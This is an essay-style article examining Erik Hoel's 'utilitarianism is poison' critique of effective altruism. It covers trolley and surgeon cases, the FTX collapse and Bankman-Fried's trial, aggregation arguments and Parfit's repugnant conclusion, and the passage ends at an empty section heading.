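# Erik Hoel's "utilitarianism is poison" critique of effective altruism and longtermism

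## What Hoel argued in August 2022

In August 2022, the American neuroscientist and essayist Erik Hoel published *Why I am not an effective altruist* in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. He argued that a "poison" in utilitarian moral philosophy runs through the effective altruism movement.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with given resources. Its members give to the charities they think save the most lives per dollar, campaign against factory farming, and work on dangers such as pandemics and advanced AI. Many of its leading figures are sympathetic to consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its consequences are. Utilitarianism is the form of consequentialism that measures consequences by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, counted equally. An effective altruist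 can reject both views, for example by believing that rights and promises bind us while still wanting a donation to do as much good as possible.

Longtermism, a later development, is the view that improving the long-run future, including by preventing human extinction, is a key moral priority. The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism, set it out for general readers in *What We Owe the Future*. In a review, Bykvist gives the book's three premises: future people count, there could be lots of them, and we can make their lives better.

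The movement's founding example comes from Peter Singer's "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", written fifty years before that book, while people in East Bengal were dying from lack of food. In the example, you walk past a shallow pond and see a child drowning. Singer argued that you ought to wade in, even though you will muddy your clothes, and that you have the same duty toward a starving stranger ten thousand miles away because distance makes no moral difference. He based this on the principle that if you can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, you ought to do it. The principle does not refer to sums of wellbeing, and a person need not be a utilitarian to accept it.

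### The book launch and the criticism contest

Hoel wrote his essay when the movement's publicity was at its height, and he begins with the cover stories in *Time*, *The New Yorker* and *The New York Times*. MacAskill's book came out on 16 August 2022, and Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* joked that if the point of a book is the publicity campaign, MacAskill was the greatest English writer since Shakespeare. Hoel says in *We owe the future, but why?*, his follow-up in The Intrinsic Perspective a week later, that he had not read the book when he wrote the original essay. That essay is therefore not an assessment of MacAskill's version of longtermism.

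The essay was out by 15 August, when a reader linked to it on the EA Forum. The forum's *Criticism and Red Teaming Contest* page dates Hoel's own repost, which he submitted as a contest entry, to the next day. In *Announcing a contest*, Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Teperowski Monrad (2022) had invited people to "red team" effective altruism, meaning to search deliberately for its flaws. They set aside $100,000, with $20,000 for each winner, $5,000 for runners-up and $1,000 for honourable mentions, and said they might add another $100,000 for work likely to change the movement's course. The money came from the FTX Future Fund Regranting Program, part of the philanthropy of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, and the Centre for Effective Altruism helped to run the contest. Hoel, who had once received some effective altruist funding, remarked that he was biting the hand that fed him.

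Hoel did not expect to win the contest. He quoted the organisers' request for arguments that "recommend some specific, realistic action or change of belief" and worried that it would favour trivial criticisms over fundamental ones. He did not quote the next sentence, in which Vaintrob and colleagues wrote that it is "fine to just point out where something is going wrong". They also did not expect a winner to meet every criterion.

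The judges announced the results on 1 October. They had received 341 submissions and gave $120,000 to 31 of them. Hoel won nothing. Some of the larger prizes went to detailed technical work, such as a review of the charity evaluator GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model, but the judges also gave $20,000 to Lukas Gloor for a proposal to rebuild population ethics and $5,000 to Nielsen (2022) for a broad critique of the movement. So the contest was open to foundational criticism, though one judge suspected that the deepest critiques tended to offer the least usable advice.

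Hoel found a warmer audience outside the movement. Current Affairs' *Defective Altruism* (2022) said that the essay "completely devastates the philosophical underpinnings" of EA. On 26 September Hoel discussed it with the economist Russ Roberts in EconTalk's *Erik Hoel on Effective Altruism, Utilitarianism, and the Repugnant Conclusion* (2022). The episode's summary keeps the word "poison" but argues more modestly that the repugnant conclusions weaken the case for effective altruists' strongest claims.

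### The argument in five steps

Hoel took his title from Bertrand Russell's 1927 lecture "Why I am not a Christian". Russell insisted that trying to live decently does not make someone a Christian, since the word implies some definite beliefs. Hoel applies the same test to effective altruists and then attacks the beliefs. His argument runs as follows:

1. Effective altruism grew out of utilitarianism and still reasons in its way.
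2. Utilitarian reasoning gives the right answer in simple, local cases.
3. When people extend that reasoning to more complicated cases, or to a whole society, they reach abhorrent verdicts everywhere, and not only in population ethics.
4. A utilitarian must therefore either accept those verdicts ("swallow the poison") or add non-utilitarian limits that block them ("dilute" it).
5. The limits are like the epicycles of ancient astronomy. They save the theory from its errors one at a time, and they leave less and less of it.

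Hoel supports the first step mostly with history. Singer is a utilitarian who promoted the movement in its early years, and MacAskill and other leaders trace their conversion to his article. This is true, but it proves less than Hoel wants. As one forum reader pointed out, plenty of vegans cite Singer's *Animal Liberation* without being utilitarians. Hoel made a better argument in his forum replies, where he pointed to the movement's habits of looking for the best option and not just a good one, estimating in rough numbers how much each action helps, and counting everyone impartially. Those habits resemble utilitarian ones even when the people who practise them don't call themselves utilitarians.

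In the second step, Hoel concedes that utilitarian reasoning is "true" in the same limited way as Newton's laws. Those laws work very well for cannonballs and for calculating loads, but they fail for the movement of galaxies or the inside of a semiconductor. Similarly, when one child is drowning and the only cost is a dry-cleaning bill, adding up the consequences gives the answer nearly everyone accepts. Thought experiments such as the pond make this reasoning look far more dependable than it is because they strip out every complication.

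For the third step, Hoel borrows the word "repugnant" from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit's repugnant conclusion is a claim in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people, or different people, exist. It holds that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Hoel complains that utilitarians treat this as a specialist puzzle about extreme cases. He uses "repugnancy" for any verdict of a moral theory that most people find abhorrent, and he thinks utilitarianism produces an astronomical number of them. His examples include the verdicts that a surgeon is right to murder a stranger for organs to save five patients, and that Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a creature that gets more pleasure from eating people than they lose by it, should be allowed to eat them.

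Hoel finds milder versions in the everyday choices of effective altruists. By their reasoning, someone who would be happier as a playwright than as a stockbroker should still become a stockbroker and give the money away. A boss who makes his employees miserable but donates much of his income may, on a strict count, do more good than harm. Hoel also wonders whether a productive effective altruist's life should count for twenty ordinary ones. Nobody in the movement had proposed that, and Hoel does not claim otherwise, but he argues that effective altruists need some extra rule to explain why it shouldn't.

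### From the pond to protected land

Hoel argues that utilitarianism works in individual cases but fails in general because its trades have no natural stopping point. Anyone who would ruin a pair of trousers to save a child accepts that a life outweighs a small expense. Since a great deal of money already goes to charity, the easiest way to apply this principle is to redirect donations. Five dollars for the local opera could go toward saving a life in Bengal instead. The same reasoning counts against giving to the museum, and then to the local homeless shelter, because a dollar buys much more outside the United States than inside it. Hoel calls this repeated movement of resources to wherever they yield more total good "utilitarian arbitrage."

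Hoel's next example is a protected wilderness, which gives pleasure to rich hikers but could instead hold automated hydroponic farms and apartment blocks full of people. If the altruist keeps making such trades, Hoel says, the earth ends up as "a squalid factory farm for humans".

The earlier trades in this series, such as moving money from an opera house to a clinic in Bengal, help people who already exist. The last one, building over a national park to make room for more people, counts creating a new life as a gain. Nothing in the pond example supports that, because the child in the pond already exists. A utilitarian who adds up the wellbeing of everyone who might ever live does count new lives as a gain, and Hoel has a real case against that utilitarian. Someone who accepts only Singer's principle can stop after the homeless shelter, a position that many effective altruists would defend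 without embarrassment.

One forum reader answered Hoel that a United States of a billion people would still be less crowded than the United Kingdom, and Hoel asked why anyone should stop at a billion. His own example of arbitrage suggests an answer. In 2017 Bankman-Fried bought Bitcoin in America and sold it in Japan, where it cost more, day after day until the two prices met. Returns in charity even out in the same way. Donors pay for the cheapest life-saving work first, so the next life costs more to save, and eventually another dollar for the opera does as much good as another dollar for malaria nets. So a stopping point exists, but if total wellbeing is the measure, it could be a very crowded planet, which is enough for Hoel's argument.

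The arbitrage argument also helps Hoel answer another common objection, that every moral theory has ugly implications. (A strict ban on lying, for instance, obliges you to tell an axe murderer where your friend is hiding.) In the follow-up, Hoel replies that theories differ in how repugnant they are and in how easily people reach the repugnant verdicts. A believer in rights or duties runs into trouble when a strange case turns up, whereas a maximiser has to look for the next trade. This seems to be the strongest part of his case, because it concerns a problem specific to maximising, which a list of horrible examples would not show.

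Hoel also objects that "morality is not a market". He thinks some goods and evils differ in kind, so no number of cured hiccups could make up for one person being torn apart by sharks. If he is right, many of the trades were never fair exchanges.

### Swallowing and epicycles

Hoel cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, as someone who swallows the poison, accepting utilitarianism's conclusions in full. Yudkowsky tells readers uneasy about weighing lives by calculation to "shut up and multiply". Hoel thinks hardly anyone will follow a movement whose members talk like this. He says most utilitarians instead dilute the poison by not following the theory to all its conclusions.

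Hoel compares utilitarians who amend their theory to Ptolemy, who put the earth at the centre of the heavens. Ptolemy explained why planets sometimes appear to move backwards by adding epicycles, smaller circles that planets trace while they travel round larger ones. With enough circles the model fits what astronomers see, but it is still wrong. Hoel's examples of moral epicycles include counting meaning as well as pleasure, ranking freedom above the number of happy people, and distinguishing between doing harm and allowing it. Some create new problems. Hoel notes that if we maximise average happiness instead of the total, we must prefer one happy person to a planet of unhappy ones. (We must also prefer that person to a planet of people who are only slightly less happy, which is harder to defend.) Effective altruists add their own rules against causing harm, sacrificing all your own interests,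 and being a fanatic.

The comparison is fair only if people add these rules to rescue the theory. Ordinary morality and law distinguished doing harm from allowing it long before utilitarianism existed. A person who has always believed both that consequences matter and that murder is wrong hasn't patched anything. Astronomers could also give up epicycles because Kepler offered them something better, and physicists can use relativity and quantum mechanics to say where Newton's laws fail. Hoel has no replacement theory. When a forum reader asked for one, he called it a high standard to set for a critic. His reply is reasonable, but without a replacement he can only tell where utilitarian reasoning stops being sound by noticing where people start to feel revulsion.

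Hoel quotes a 2021 paper co-written by Nick Beckstead, then head of the FTX Foundation, as evidence that nobody can repair utilitarianism. For gambles with tiny probabilities and enormous payoffs, the paper leaves three options, all of which it calls "deeply unpalatable". We can pass up arbitrarily great gains to prevent a small increase in risk, stake arbitrarily great gains on a minute chance of something much larger, or rank prospects inconsistently, so that A beats B and B beats C, yet A does not beat C. But anyone who ranks risky prospects faces this difficulty, whatever their moral theory, so it does little to show that utilitarianism is at fault.

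### "Dilute, dilute, dilute"

Hoel's essay is surprisingly friendly toward effective altruists, even though it calls utilitarianism poison. He writes that they "add a lot of good to the world", and he thinks they are right about AI safety and animal suffering, among other things. The reader who started the forum thread *Discussion on Erik Hoel's "Why I am not an effective altruist"* told others that the essay was "not a hit piece".

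Hoel advises the movement to keep diluting its utilitarianism "until everyone is basically just drinking water". He says effective altruists should talk about longtermism, which he presents here as a diluted and welcome form of their philosophy, since few people object to caring about humanity's future. They should fund AI safety without first proving that it does more good than mosquito nets, and also fund Mars colonies, blogging prizes and his own field, the science of consciousness. They can keep the utilitarian calculations as "a fig leaf". Hoel admits this may sound glib but insists he means it.

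One forum reader thought Hoel had contradicted himself. Early on, Hoel says that the poison is present in "even the smallest drop", and later that "diluting something doesn't actually make it not poison". Yet he then recommends diluting it until everyone everywhere can drink it. By the reader's reasoning, if everyone can drink it, so can Hoel, and he is advising effective altruists to do what he criticised them for.

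The poison metaphor causes much of the trouble, because real poisons become harmless at low doses. Without it, Hoel is arguing that utilitarianism is false, even with exceptions added, but that people who profess it may still behave well if they no longer use it to decide what to do. For example, an astrologer who chooses investments by reading company accounts, and consults the stars afterwards for show, holds a false theory but may do no harm with it. In his follow-up, Hoel similarly describes EA as "good in practice but based on bad philosophical reasoning". The distinction between theory and conduct also explains his title. By Russell's test, an effective altruist must hold some definite belief, and Hoel can applaud the grants without holding it.

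The two claims are consistent on this reading, but it fits the movement Hoel recommends better than the one he describes, because he thinks the theory still influences what the movement does. On the forum he argued that if saving a life by donation differs in kind from pulling a child out of a pond, the movement's ordinary giving may not maximise the good at all. It is also not obvious that the calculations could become a fig leaf without changing which causes get the money, including some that Hoel admires.

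He also tells effective altruists that their private reasons don't matter, and that among themselves they can "just say the normies don't have the stomachs of steel" that they have. People who talked like that would still believe the undiluted theory and would only be hiding it. Philosophers call a moral theory esoteric when its own standards favour keeping it from the public. Sebo (2024) examines whether effective altruism has this problem, alongside the more familiar charges that it demands too much and neglects injustice. People can still act on a hidden theory when nobody else sees the decision, so dilution would make the theory harmless only if effective altruists stopped acting on it in private too. Hoel does not ask them to do that.

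## Killing one to save five: the rogue surgeon and the collapse of FTX

Hoel's main evidence that utilitarian reasoning fails outside simple cases is a series of thought experiments in which killing one person saves five. In his August essay in The Intrinsic Perspective, he recalls a college professor who described a runaway trolley heading for five people and asked who would switch it onto a track where it would kill one. (The philosopher Philippa Foot proposed the first case of this kind, as *Medical ethics and the trolley Problem* recounts, and thought the driver should turn.) Most of the class raised their hands, but most did not when the professor asked who would push an obese person in front of the trolley to stop it. Hoel ends with a surgeon who has five patients close to organ failure. The surgeon goes out at night, drags a healthy stranger into an alley, cuts the stranger's throat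 and takes the organs. "Same math," Hoel writes, but he thinks the vast majority of people find it wrong.

In every case one person dies and five live, but the cases differ in other ways. The person on the side track dies as a side effect of the rescue, and if he jumped clear the five would still live. The person on the bridge is the means of the rescue, and somebody has to push him. The surgeon also kills by force and as a means, but he seeks out a victim who had nothing to do with the danger, betrays a profession that depends on trust, and has to keep the killing secret.

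### What most people think

Hoel often appeals to majority opinion, and there is good evidence of what most people think about the two trolley cases. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed answers from 70,000 people who had tried a version of the trolley problem on a website about the ethics of self-driving cars. They were asked what a man standing by the tracks should do. Averaged across countries, 81% chose to switch the trolley and 51% chose to push a large man off a footbridge. In a third case, 72% chose to switch the trolley into a worker whose body would stop it, which makes his death the means of rescue but doesn't require anyone to push him. Support for the three choices ranked in the same order in all 42 countries. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a separate study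 of 45 countries by Bago and colleagues, who also found more support for switching than for pushing in every country.

Hoel is right that agreement falls as the cases get worse, but his class is a poor guide to how far it falls, since about half of this much larger group would push. The figure for the general public may well be lower, because Awad and colleagues relied on volunteers and estimate that a third were young, college-educated men. They also did not ask about the surgeon, the case on which Hoel relies most, though probably very few people would approve of him.

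Awad and colleagues also found that people accept sacrifice more readily in countries where it is easy to make new friends and partners, with a correlation of 0.64 for pushing. They suggest that where relationships are hard to replace, people avoid opinions that make others distrust them. Earlier experiments showed that people who endorse sacrifice seem less trustworthy. If this explanation is right, some of the revulsion that Hoel treats as moral insight may be concern for one's reputation. Distrust of those who endorse sacrifice also supports his warning that a movement which endorses it will struggle to attract followers.

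### Would a utilitarian do it?

When Hoel posted the essay on the EA Forum, a reader named Nathan Young replied that utilitarians would not murder one person to save five. Young argued that the police would arrest them, and they could no longer help the many people they could save more easily, since a donation can save a life cheaply. Hoel answered that this makes murder a bad idea only for a killer who is likely to get caught. He finds it repugnant that utilitarianism implies you should kill the stranger and keep quiet if you could get away with it.

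Hoel added that effective altruists already do what the surgeon does when they move money from the United States, where it would save one life, to a poorer country, where it would save five. This is a bad comparison, because the donor kills nobody and the American has no claim on the donor's money like the stranger's claim to his own kidneys. The two acts are alike only if there is no moral difference between killing people and failing to save them, and many donors believe there is.

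*The rights objection*, a chapter of MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell's textbook *An Introduction to Utilitarianism* (2023), gives Young's reply a firmer basis. In its version of the surgeon case, adapted from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, a healthy man called Chuck comes to hospital for a check-up and turns out to be an organ match for five dying patients. If the public learned that a doctor had killed him, people would stay away from hospitals, and more than five of them might die. The doctor can't be sure of keeping the killing secret, so a utilitarian has to count that risk.

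Whether this argument rules out the murder depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance is 10% and that discovery would lead to sixty deaths. The expected loss is seven lives, including Chuck's, so the doctor should not kill him to save five. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss falls to 1.6 lives and the calculation favours murder.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that a doctor who arrives at the second answer should distrust it, because most people who conclude that a murder would do good are mistaken. Another forum reader put a similar argument to Hoel, drawn from Yudkowsky's essay "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)", which argues that people easily find noble reasons for grabbing power, so anyone who reasons their way to harming an innocent person should suspect their reasoning. Hoel thought this doubt was selective. He said that if we can't trust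 our thinking, we can't trust any of it, yet utilitarians raise the doubt only about conclusions they would rather not endorse.

Selective doubt can be reasonable, though. A judge who trusts her own reasoning will still refuse to try her brother. People who persuade themselves that a killing or a theft is for the best often stand to gain from it, and nobody can undo a murder. But Yudkowsky's argument depends on human weakness, and he accepts that a mind without that weakness would be right to kill one innocent person to save five. His reply may answer Hoel's complaint about selectivity, but it doesn't answer Hoel's objection to the theory.

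Utilitarians separate a criterion of rightness, which is what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is how people should choose what to do. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong compares this to golf: the laws of physics govern the ball's flight, but golfers don't calculate the forces before they swing. Similarly, total wellbeing could be what makes acts right even if people do more good by sticking to rules against killing, lying and stealing. Amanda Askell's *Act utilitarianism* (2017) explained the distinction on the EA Forum five years before Hoel's essay.

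This is not one of Hoel's epicycles, because the reason for the rules is itself utilitarian. It also gives a good answer to anyone who expects consistent utilitarians to become murderers, but it concedes Hoel's point about the theory. MacAskill and colleagues list "biting the bullet" among the possible responses, which means accepting that the doctor should kill Chuck if it really would have the best results. *What a way to go*, a post on the EA Forum, goes further and argues that once the details of the case are clear, the verdict is "quite plain to common sense", though laws and norms should still stop real doctors from reasoning this way. People who hold this view swallow the theory, in Hoel's terms, rather than dilute it, but they still live by ordinary rules.

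In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, Hooker warns that it can be problematic to tell people to decide by rules while denying that rules help make acts right. A doctor who obeyed a rule against killing in the rare case where killing would have done more good would have to believe he had acted wrongly.

MacAskill and colleagues also argue that rival views do no better. Suppose that killing Chuck would let scientists grow organs for a million people. Someone who still refuses must let the million die, and someone who agrees must explain why saving a million people justifies killing him when saving five did not. A vague threshold is awkward, but most people would probably prefer it to a theory that justifies killing one person to save two.

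Hoel discussed consequentialism with the writer Sam Harris on 7 December 2022, in *Moral Knowledge*, an episode of Harris's podcast. According to Summify's *Moral Knowledge*, a machine-made summary, they discussed the surgeon case, and Harris defended consequentialism as a claim about moral truth rather than a method for making decisions. This defence works in practice only if people who hold the theory keep to the rules even when their own calculations favour breaking them. The collapse of FTX a month earlier had given effective altruists an urgent reason to ask whether such people do.

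### Hoel's case against the movement

Bankman-Fried's exchange stopped letting customers withdraw their money in November 2022 and filed for bankruptcy on the 11th. Later that month, in his essay *FTX* in The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel called Bankman-Fried effective altruism's "Frankenstein's monster". Hoel, who had received $6,500 from the exchange's charitable fund, accepted that almost nobody in the movement had known what was going on inside the company. But he thought the collapse was what happens when someone takes the movement's moral philosophy to its logical conclusion, and wrote that Bankman-Fried "became the serial killer surgeon".

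Hoel supports this with Bankman-Fried's history. When Bankman-Fried was a student, MacAskill suggested "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. Nishad Singh, one of FTX's senior staff, said that at the start all its employees and funding came from effective altruism. On a blog in 2012, Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and, more specifically, "a Benthamite", after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham.

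His attitude to risk also had support within the movement. Most people should avoid staking everything they own, because doubling their money would help them much less than losing it would hurt them. But a donor's second $10 billion may do nearly as much good as the first, because the world's problems are so large. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation, told Bankman-Fried in an interview that staking $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be "madness" for an individual but "not so crazy" for an altruist. Bankman-Fried completely agreed.

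Bankman-Fried went much further in a conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen in March 2022. Cowen described a game with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth's value and a 49% chance of destroying everything, and asked whether he would play it, and keep playing. Bankman-Fried said yes, with a caveat about whether the second Earth really added as much value as the first. Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so a strict maximiser never has a reason to stop. After ten rounds the expected value has risen by about 22%, but the chance that anything still exists is 0.51 to the tenth power, or roughly one in 840.

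The bets that Wiblin and Cowen described can't end below zero, but a company that gambles with other people's deposits can leave the world worse off than if it had never existed. Hoel makes a related point by changing Singer's pond example. In his version, the passer-by who might jump in to save the child would be risking an expensive suit that he has borrowed.

### The leaders' reply

On the day of the bankruptcy, MacAskill wrote that the movement had for years stressed honesty and respect for ordinary moral limits. He said that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, Bankman-Fried had not listened. MacAskill and others pointed to earlier statements, including his own that it is "plausibly" wrong to do harm even for the best outcome. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, said that following the rules is right in most normal situations. He called this basic rule utilitarianism,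 the view that people should follow whichever rules would do the most good.

Hoel replied that Bankman-Fried knew about rule utilitarianism and had written a blog post rejecting it. The post gave a standard objection that one can add an exception to a rule whenever breaking it would do more good, and that with enough exceptions the view becomes the same as judging each act by its results. The post shows that Bankman-Fried was well informed, but it proves less than Hoel suggests. Someone can reject rule utilitarianism as an account of what makes acts right and still follow strict rules when making decisions, which is what MacAskill and colleagues recommend. To show that the philosophy led to the fraud, Hoel needed evidence that Bankman-Fried had also rejected the rules in practice.

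Hoel's best evidence at the time was a text exchange between Bankman-Fried and Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist and effective altruist. Piper asked whether "the ethics stuff" had been mostly a front, and Bankman-Fried replied "yeah", adding that this was not all of it but a lot. Many readers concluded that he had never believed in effective altruism. Hoel thought the front might instead have been Bankman-Fried's earlier statement, which Piper had just reminded him of, that people shouldn't do unethical things for the greater good. Piper agreed that the exchange was ambiguous.

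### What the trial added

Hoel wrote before prosecutors had charged Bankman-Fried, and he thought FTX might have been something like a bank with too many bad assets. But the trial established that Bankman-Fried had let Alameda Research, his trading firm, take billions of dollars of customers' deposits while FTX told customers their money was safe. In November 2023 a New York jury convicted him on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion. His lawyers had argued for leniency because the bankruptcy estate expected to repay customers, but Kaplan said that a thief who gambles with stolen money and wins does not deserve a lighter sentence. In November 2025 the defence asked a federal appeals court for a new trial.

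The trial also produced the evidence that Hoel had lacked. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that Bankman-Fried had told her he was a utilitarian and did not think rules against lying and stealing fitted into that. She had pleaded guilty and was cooperating with prosecutors, which gave her reason to help them, but her account fits Hoel's reading of the text messages well. It doesn't rule out that Bankman-Fried also wanted to be rich and important, and some of the customers' money went on expensive property and political donations.

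There is strong evidence that effective altruism influenced Bankman-Fried's choice of career and his appetite for risk, and some evidence that utilitarian ideas helped him excuse the theft. But one case can't show that such ideas make fraud more likely. Bernard Madoff ran a larger fraud without them, and thousands of effective altruists have given away money they earned honestly. To measure the effect, somebody would have to compare effective altruists with similar people in finance who had never encountered Singer's ideas.

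A single case can still show that a safeguard can fail. Bankman-Fried had heard utilitarian arguments for following the rules from people he respected, and he broke the rules anyway. Harris said soon after the collapse that it made no difference to his own commitment, and that criticising consequentialism for having bad consequences is confused. This seems right as a point about whether the theory is true. But consequentialists especially should care what happens when ambitious young donors come to believe it, and Hoel's warning about that looks more credible after the trial than before.

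Hoel predicted that effective altruism would never recover. He expected many of its charities to survive but the movement to lose its intellectual and cultural momentum. StationLM's *EA, AI, and the End of Work* (2026), a machine-generated summary of a conversation between Harris and MacAskill, reports that the movement's funding had grown by 50% in a year to about $2 billion, and that pledges to give were growing by 20–30% a year. The growth in pledges is the stronger evidence against Hoel's prediction, since it suggests that people are still adopting the movement's ideas.

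## Whether many small goods can outweigh a great evil

People can object to the rogue surgeon because he kills, even if they accept adding up benefits and harms across people. Hoel uses an example about hiccups and sharks to challenge the adding itself. Suppose you can either spare a googolplex of people a hiccup or save one person from "getting slowly torn limb from limb by sadistic mutant sharks". (A googolplex is a 1 followed by a googol of zeros, and a googol is a 1 followed by a hundred zeros.) According to the passage that Hoel quotes in The Intrinsic Perspective, if hiccups are bad at all, some number of them must be worse than the attack. Hoel replies that no such number exists.

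Hoel gives the passage soon after a quotation from Yudkowsky, so readers will take it for Yudkowsky's. It comes from *Feeling Moral*, an essay in *Rationality*, a 2015 collection of Yudkowsky's edited blog posts. In his original post, "Circular Altruism" (2008), the example was specks of dust in a vast number of eyes, which add up to something worse than fifty years of torture. It is unclear who changed the example to hiccups for the book, though it may have been an editor. Rob Bensinger, who announced the book, took credit only for its new introductions, but one reader complained that the editing had weakened other examples. Hoel's objection applies to Yudkowsky whoever wrote the lines about hiccups, because he had already defended the same conclusion about dust.

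Hoel also changes the case. In *Feeling Moral* you choose which misfortune to prevent, but Hoel has you hold a little girl above the sharks and drop her, which brings back the problem of killing from the surgeon case. He then imagines a worldwide vote in which people ask you to save the girl because they don't mind an occasional hiccup. People surely would vote that way, but those who knew about the girl would be far more upset by her death than by a hiccup, so even a utilitarian could treat the vote as a reason to save her. The original case is a better test because nobody kills anyone and the people with hiccups don't have to know about the sharks.

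### What "well-ordered" means

Hoel explains this by saying that goods and evils are not "well-ordered". Mathematicians use that term for a property his argument doesn't need. A partial order is a consistent ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. For example, if one job offer beats another only when it has both better pay and a shorter commute, an offer with better pay and a longer commute is neither above nor below its rival. A total order ranks every pair, as size does for numbers. A well-order is a total order in which every non-empty collection of items has a lowest member. The counting numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on are well-ordered, but the positive fractions are not, because there is always a smaller one.

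Hoel says that "well-ordered" means we can rank everything from greatest to least, but that describes a total order. Utilitarians who measure wellbeing on a continuous scale don't believe in a well-order either, so the lack of one is no objection to their view. Hoel also says that goods and evils form a partial order, in which hiccups and shark attacks are "totally incomparable". But if they were incomparable, nobody could say that preventing the attack was better, and he plainly thinks it is.

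Hoel can keep his intuition without any of this. He can rank outcomes by the number of shark attacks, with fewer being better, and use hiccups only to break ties, as a dictionary uses the second letter only to order words that share the first. Under this ranking, which philosophers call lexical, every pair of outcomes can be compared, yet one attack is worse than any number of hiccups. The ranking is even a well-order in the strict sense, because any collection of outcomes has a least bad one, which is the one with the fewest hiccups among those with the fewest attacks.

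So Hoel could still be right about the hiccups even if evils are perfectly well-ordered. He has to deny that enough of a small quantity always exceeds a large one, a principle that mathematicians call the Archimedean property and that holds for lengths and weights. *Feeling Moral* also overstates its case by accusing people who reject the conclusion of "decision-theoretic incoherence". A lexical ranking is consistent and breaks only the continuity axiom of standard decision theory, which rules out infinitely large differences in value.

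Hoel's follow-up in The Intrinsic Perspective fits the lexical reading. Readers had asked how, without an equation, he could be sure that a holocaust is worse than a stubbed toe. He answered that one can rank the holocaust as worse and still hold that no number of stubbed toes adds up to it.

Many philosophers share the intuition. T. M. Scanlon, who is not a utilitarian, imagined a technician trapped in a television station's transmitter room and suffering painful electric shocks. His colleagues would have to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes to free him at once. Scanlon thought they should do it no matter how many people were watching.

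### What strict priority costs

The trouble starts when we consider the harms between a shark attack and a hiccup. Suppose that 20 steps lead from one to the other, each to a slightly milder harm, through lost limbs, broken bones and headaches. At each step, it seems plausible that 1,000 people suffering the milder harm is worse than one person suffering the harm just above it. Then 1,000 cases of the first milder harm outweigh the attack, a million cases of the next outweigh it, and so on. After 20 steps, 1,000 to the 20th power, or 10^60, hiccups outweigh the attack, and a googolplex is far more than that.

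Besides the exchange rate, the argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that "worse than" is transitive, so if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. The second is that replacing one person's harm with 1,000 milder ones makes things worse regardless of what happens to everybody else. Most people who reject the result prefer to deny one of the steps. They then have to say, for instance, that no number of lost feet is worse than one lost leg.

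Hoel's partial order is useful only in the middle of the chain. He could say that the ranking gradually becomes incomplete, so that for some neighbouring harms neither side of the trade is worse. This avoids a sharp line between serious and trivial harms, but he would still have to accept that a googolplex of lost feet might be no worse than a lost leg.

Strict priority has another problem when outcomes are uncertain. If preventing shark attacks always comes first, then any cut in the chance of one, even by one in a trillion, matters more than curing everybody's hiccups for ever. Hiccups would count only in a tie, and ties would almost never arise, because we can nearly always do something to make a dreadful death slightly less likely. Nobody lives by this rule. People accept a small risk of a shark attack to swim in the sea for fun, for example.

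People's willingness to take such risks is also the best support for aggregation. Suppose each of 10^20 people would rather face a one in 10^15 chance of a shark attack than have a hiccup. If they all get what they prefer, we should expect about 100,000 attacks. A believer in strict priority has to call this a terrible outcome and say everyone should have had the hiccup, even though each person reasonably chose the risk.

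*Feeling Moral* then compares a $700,000 fundraiser for one bone marrow transplant with mosquito nets that would save about 200 children. Lives are at stake on both sides, so even someone who thinks no number of hiccups could outweigh a death would choose the nets. Much of effective altruists' giving involves similar choices. Hoel's objection matters more when GiveWell compares extra income for poor families with deaths prevented, because someone must then decide how many modest gains are worth a life.

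### The repugnant conclusion, with and without adding up

Parfit's repugnant conclusion applies the same kind of sum to whole lives. On a scale where zero is a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding, ten billion people at welfare 90 have a total welfare of 900 billion. Any population of more than 900 billion people at welfare 1, where life is barely worth living, has a larger total, so a total utilitarian must call it better.

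Hoel gets to this conclusion by utilitarian arbitrage, and he thinks that theories without a maximising rule are safer. But Parfit found another route, the mere addition paradox, that doesn't begin with totals:

- **World A** has 10 billion people at welfare 90.
- **World A+** has the same people and another 10 billion at welfare 50, who live out of contact with them. The newcomers are glad to be alive and harm nobody, so A+ does not seem worse than A.
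- **World B** has 20 billion people at welfare 75. Compared with A+, total welfare rises from 1,400 billion to 1,500 billion, the average rises from 70 to 75, and the inequality disappears, so B seems better than A+.

It seems to follow that B is not worse than A. Repeating the steps enough times leads to an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living.

A partial order offers a way out because it can leave some pairs unranked, so "not worse than" need not be transitive. For example, a well-paid distant job with a slight pay cut may be no worse than a quiet job near home, which may be no worse than the distant job at full pay. Yet the pay cut still makes the distant job worse. Hoel could similarly say that A and A+ are unranked.

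The philosopher Michael Huemer later made the argument harder to reject. His version also starts with 10 billion people at welfare 90. The first change raises them all to 91 and adds 990 billion people at welfare 1. This seems to be an improvement, because everyone who would have existed anyway gains and the newcomers have lives worth living. The second change gives all 1,000 billion people welfare 2, which raises the total from 1,900 billion to 2,000 billion and makes everyone equal. "Better than" is transitive even if some worlds can't be ranked against each other, so the last world is better than the first. Many people would object to anyone doing this to the original 10 billion, but the argument is only about which world is better. MacAskill, among others, leans towards accepting the conclusion.

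### What philosophers have proved

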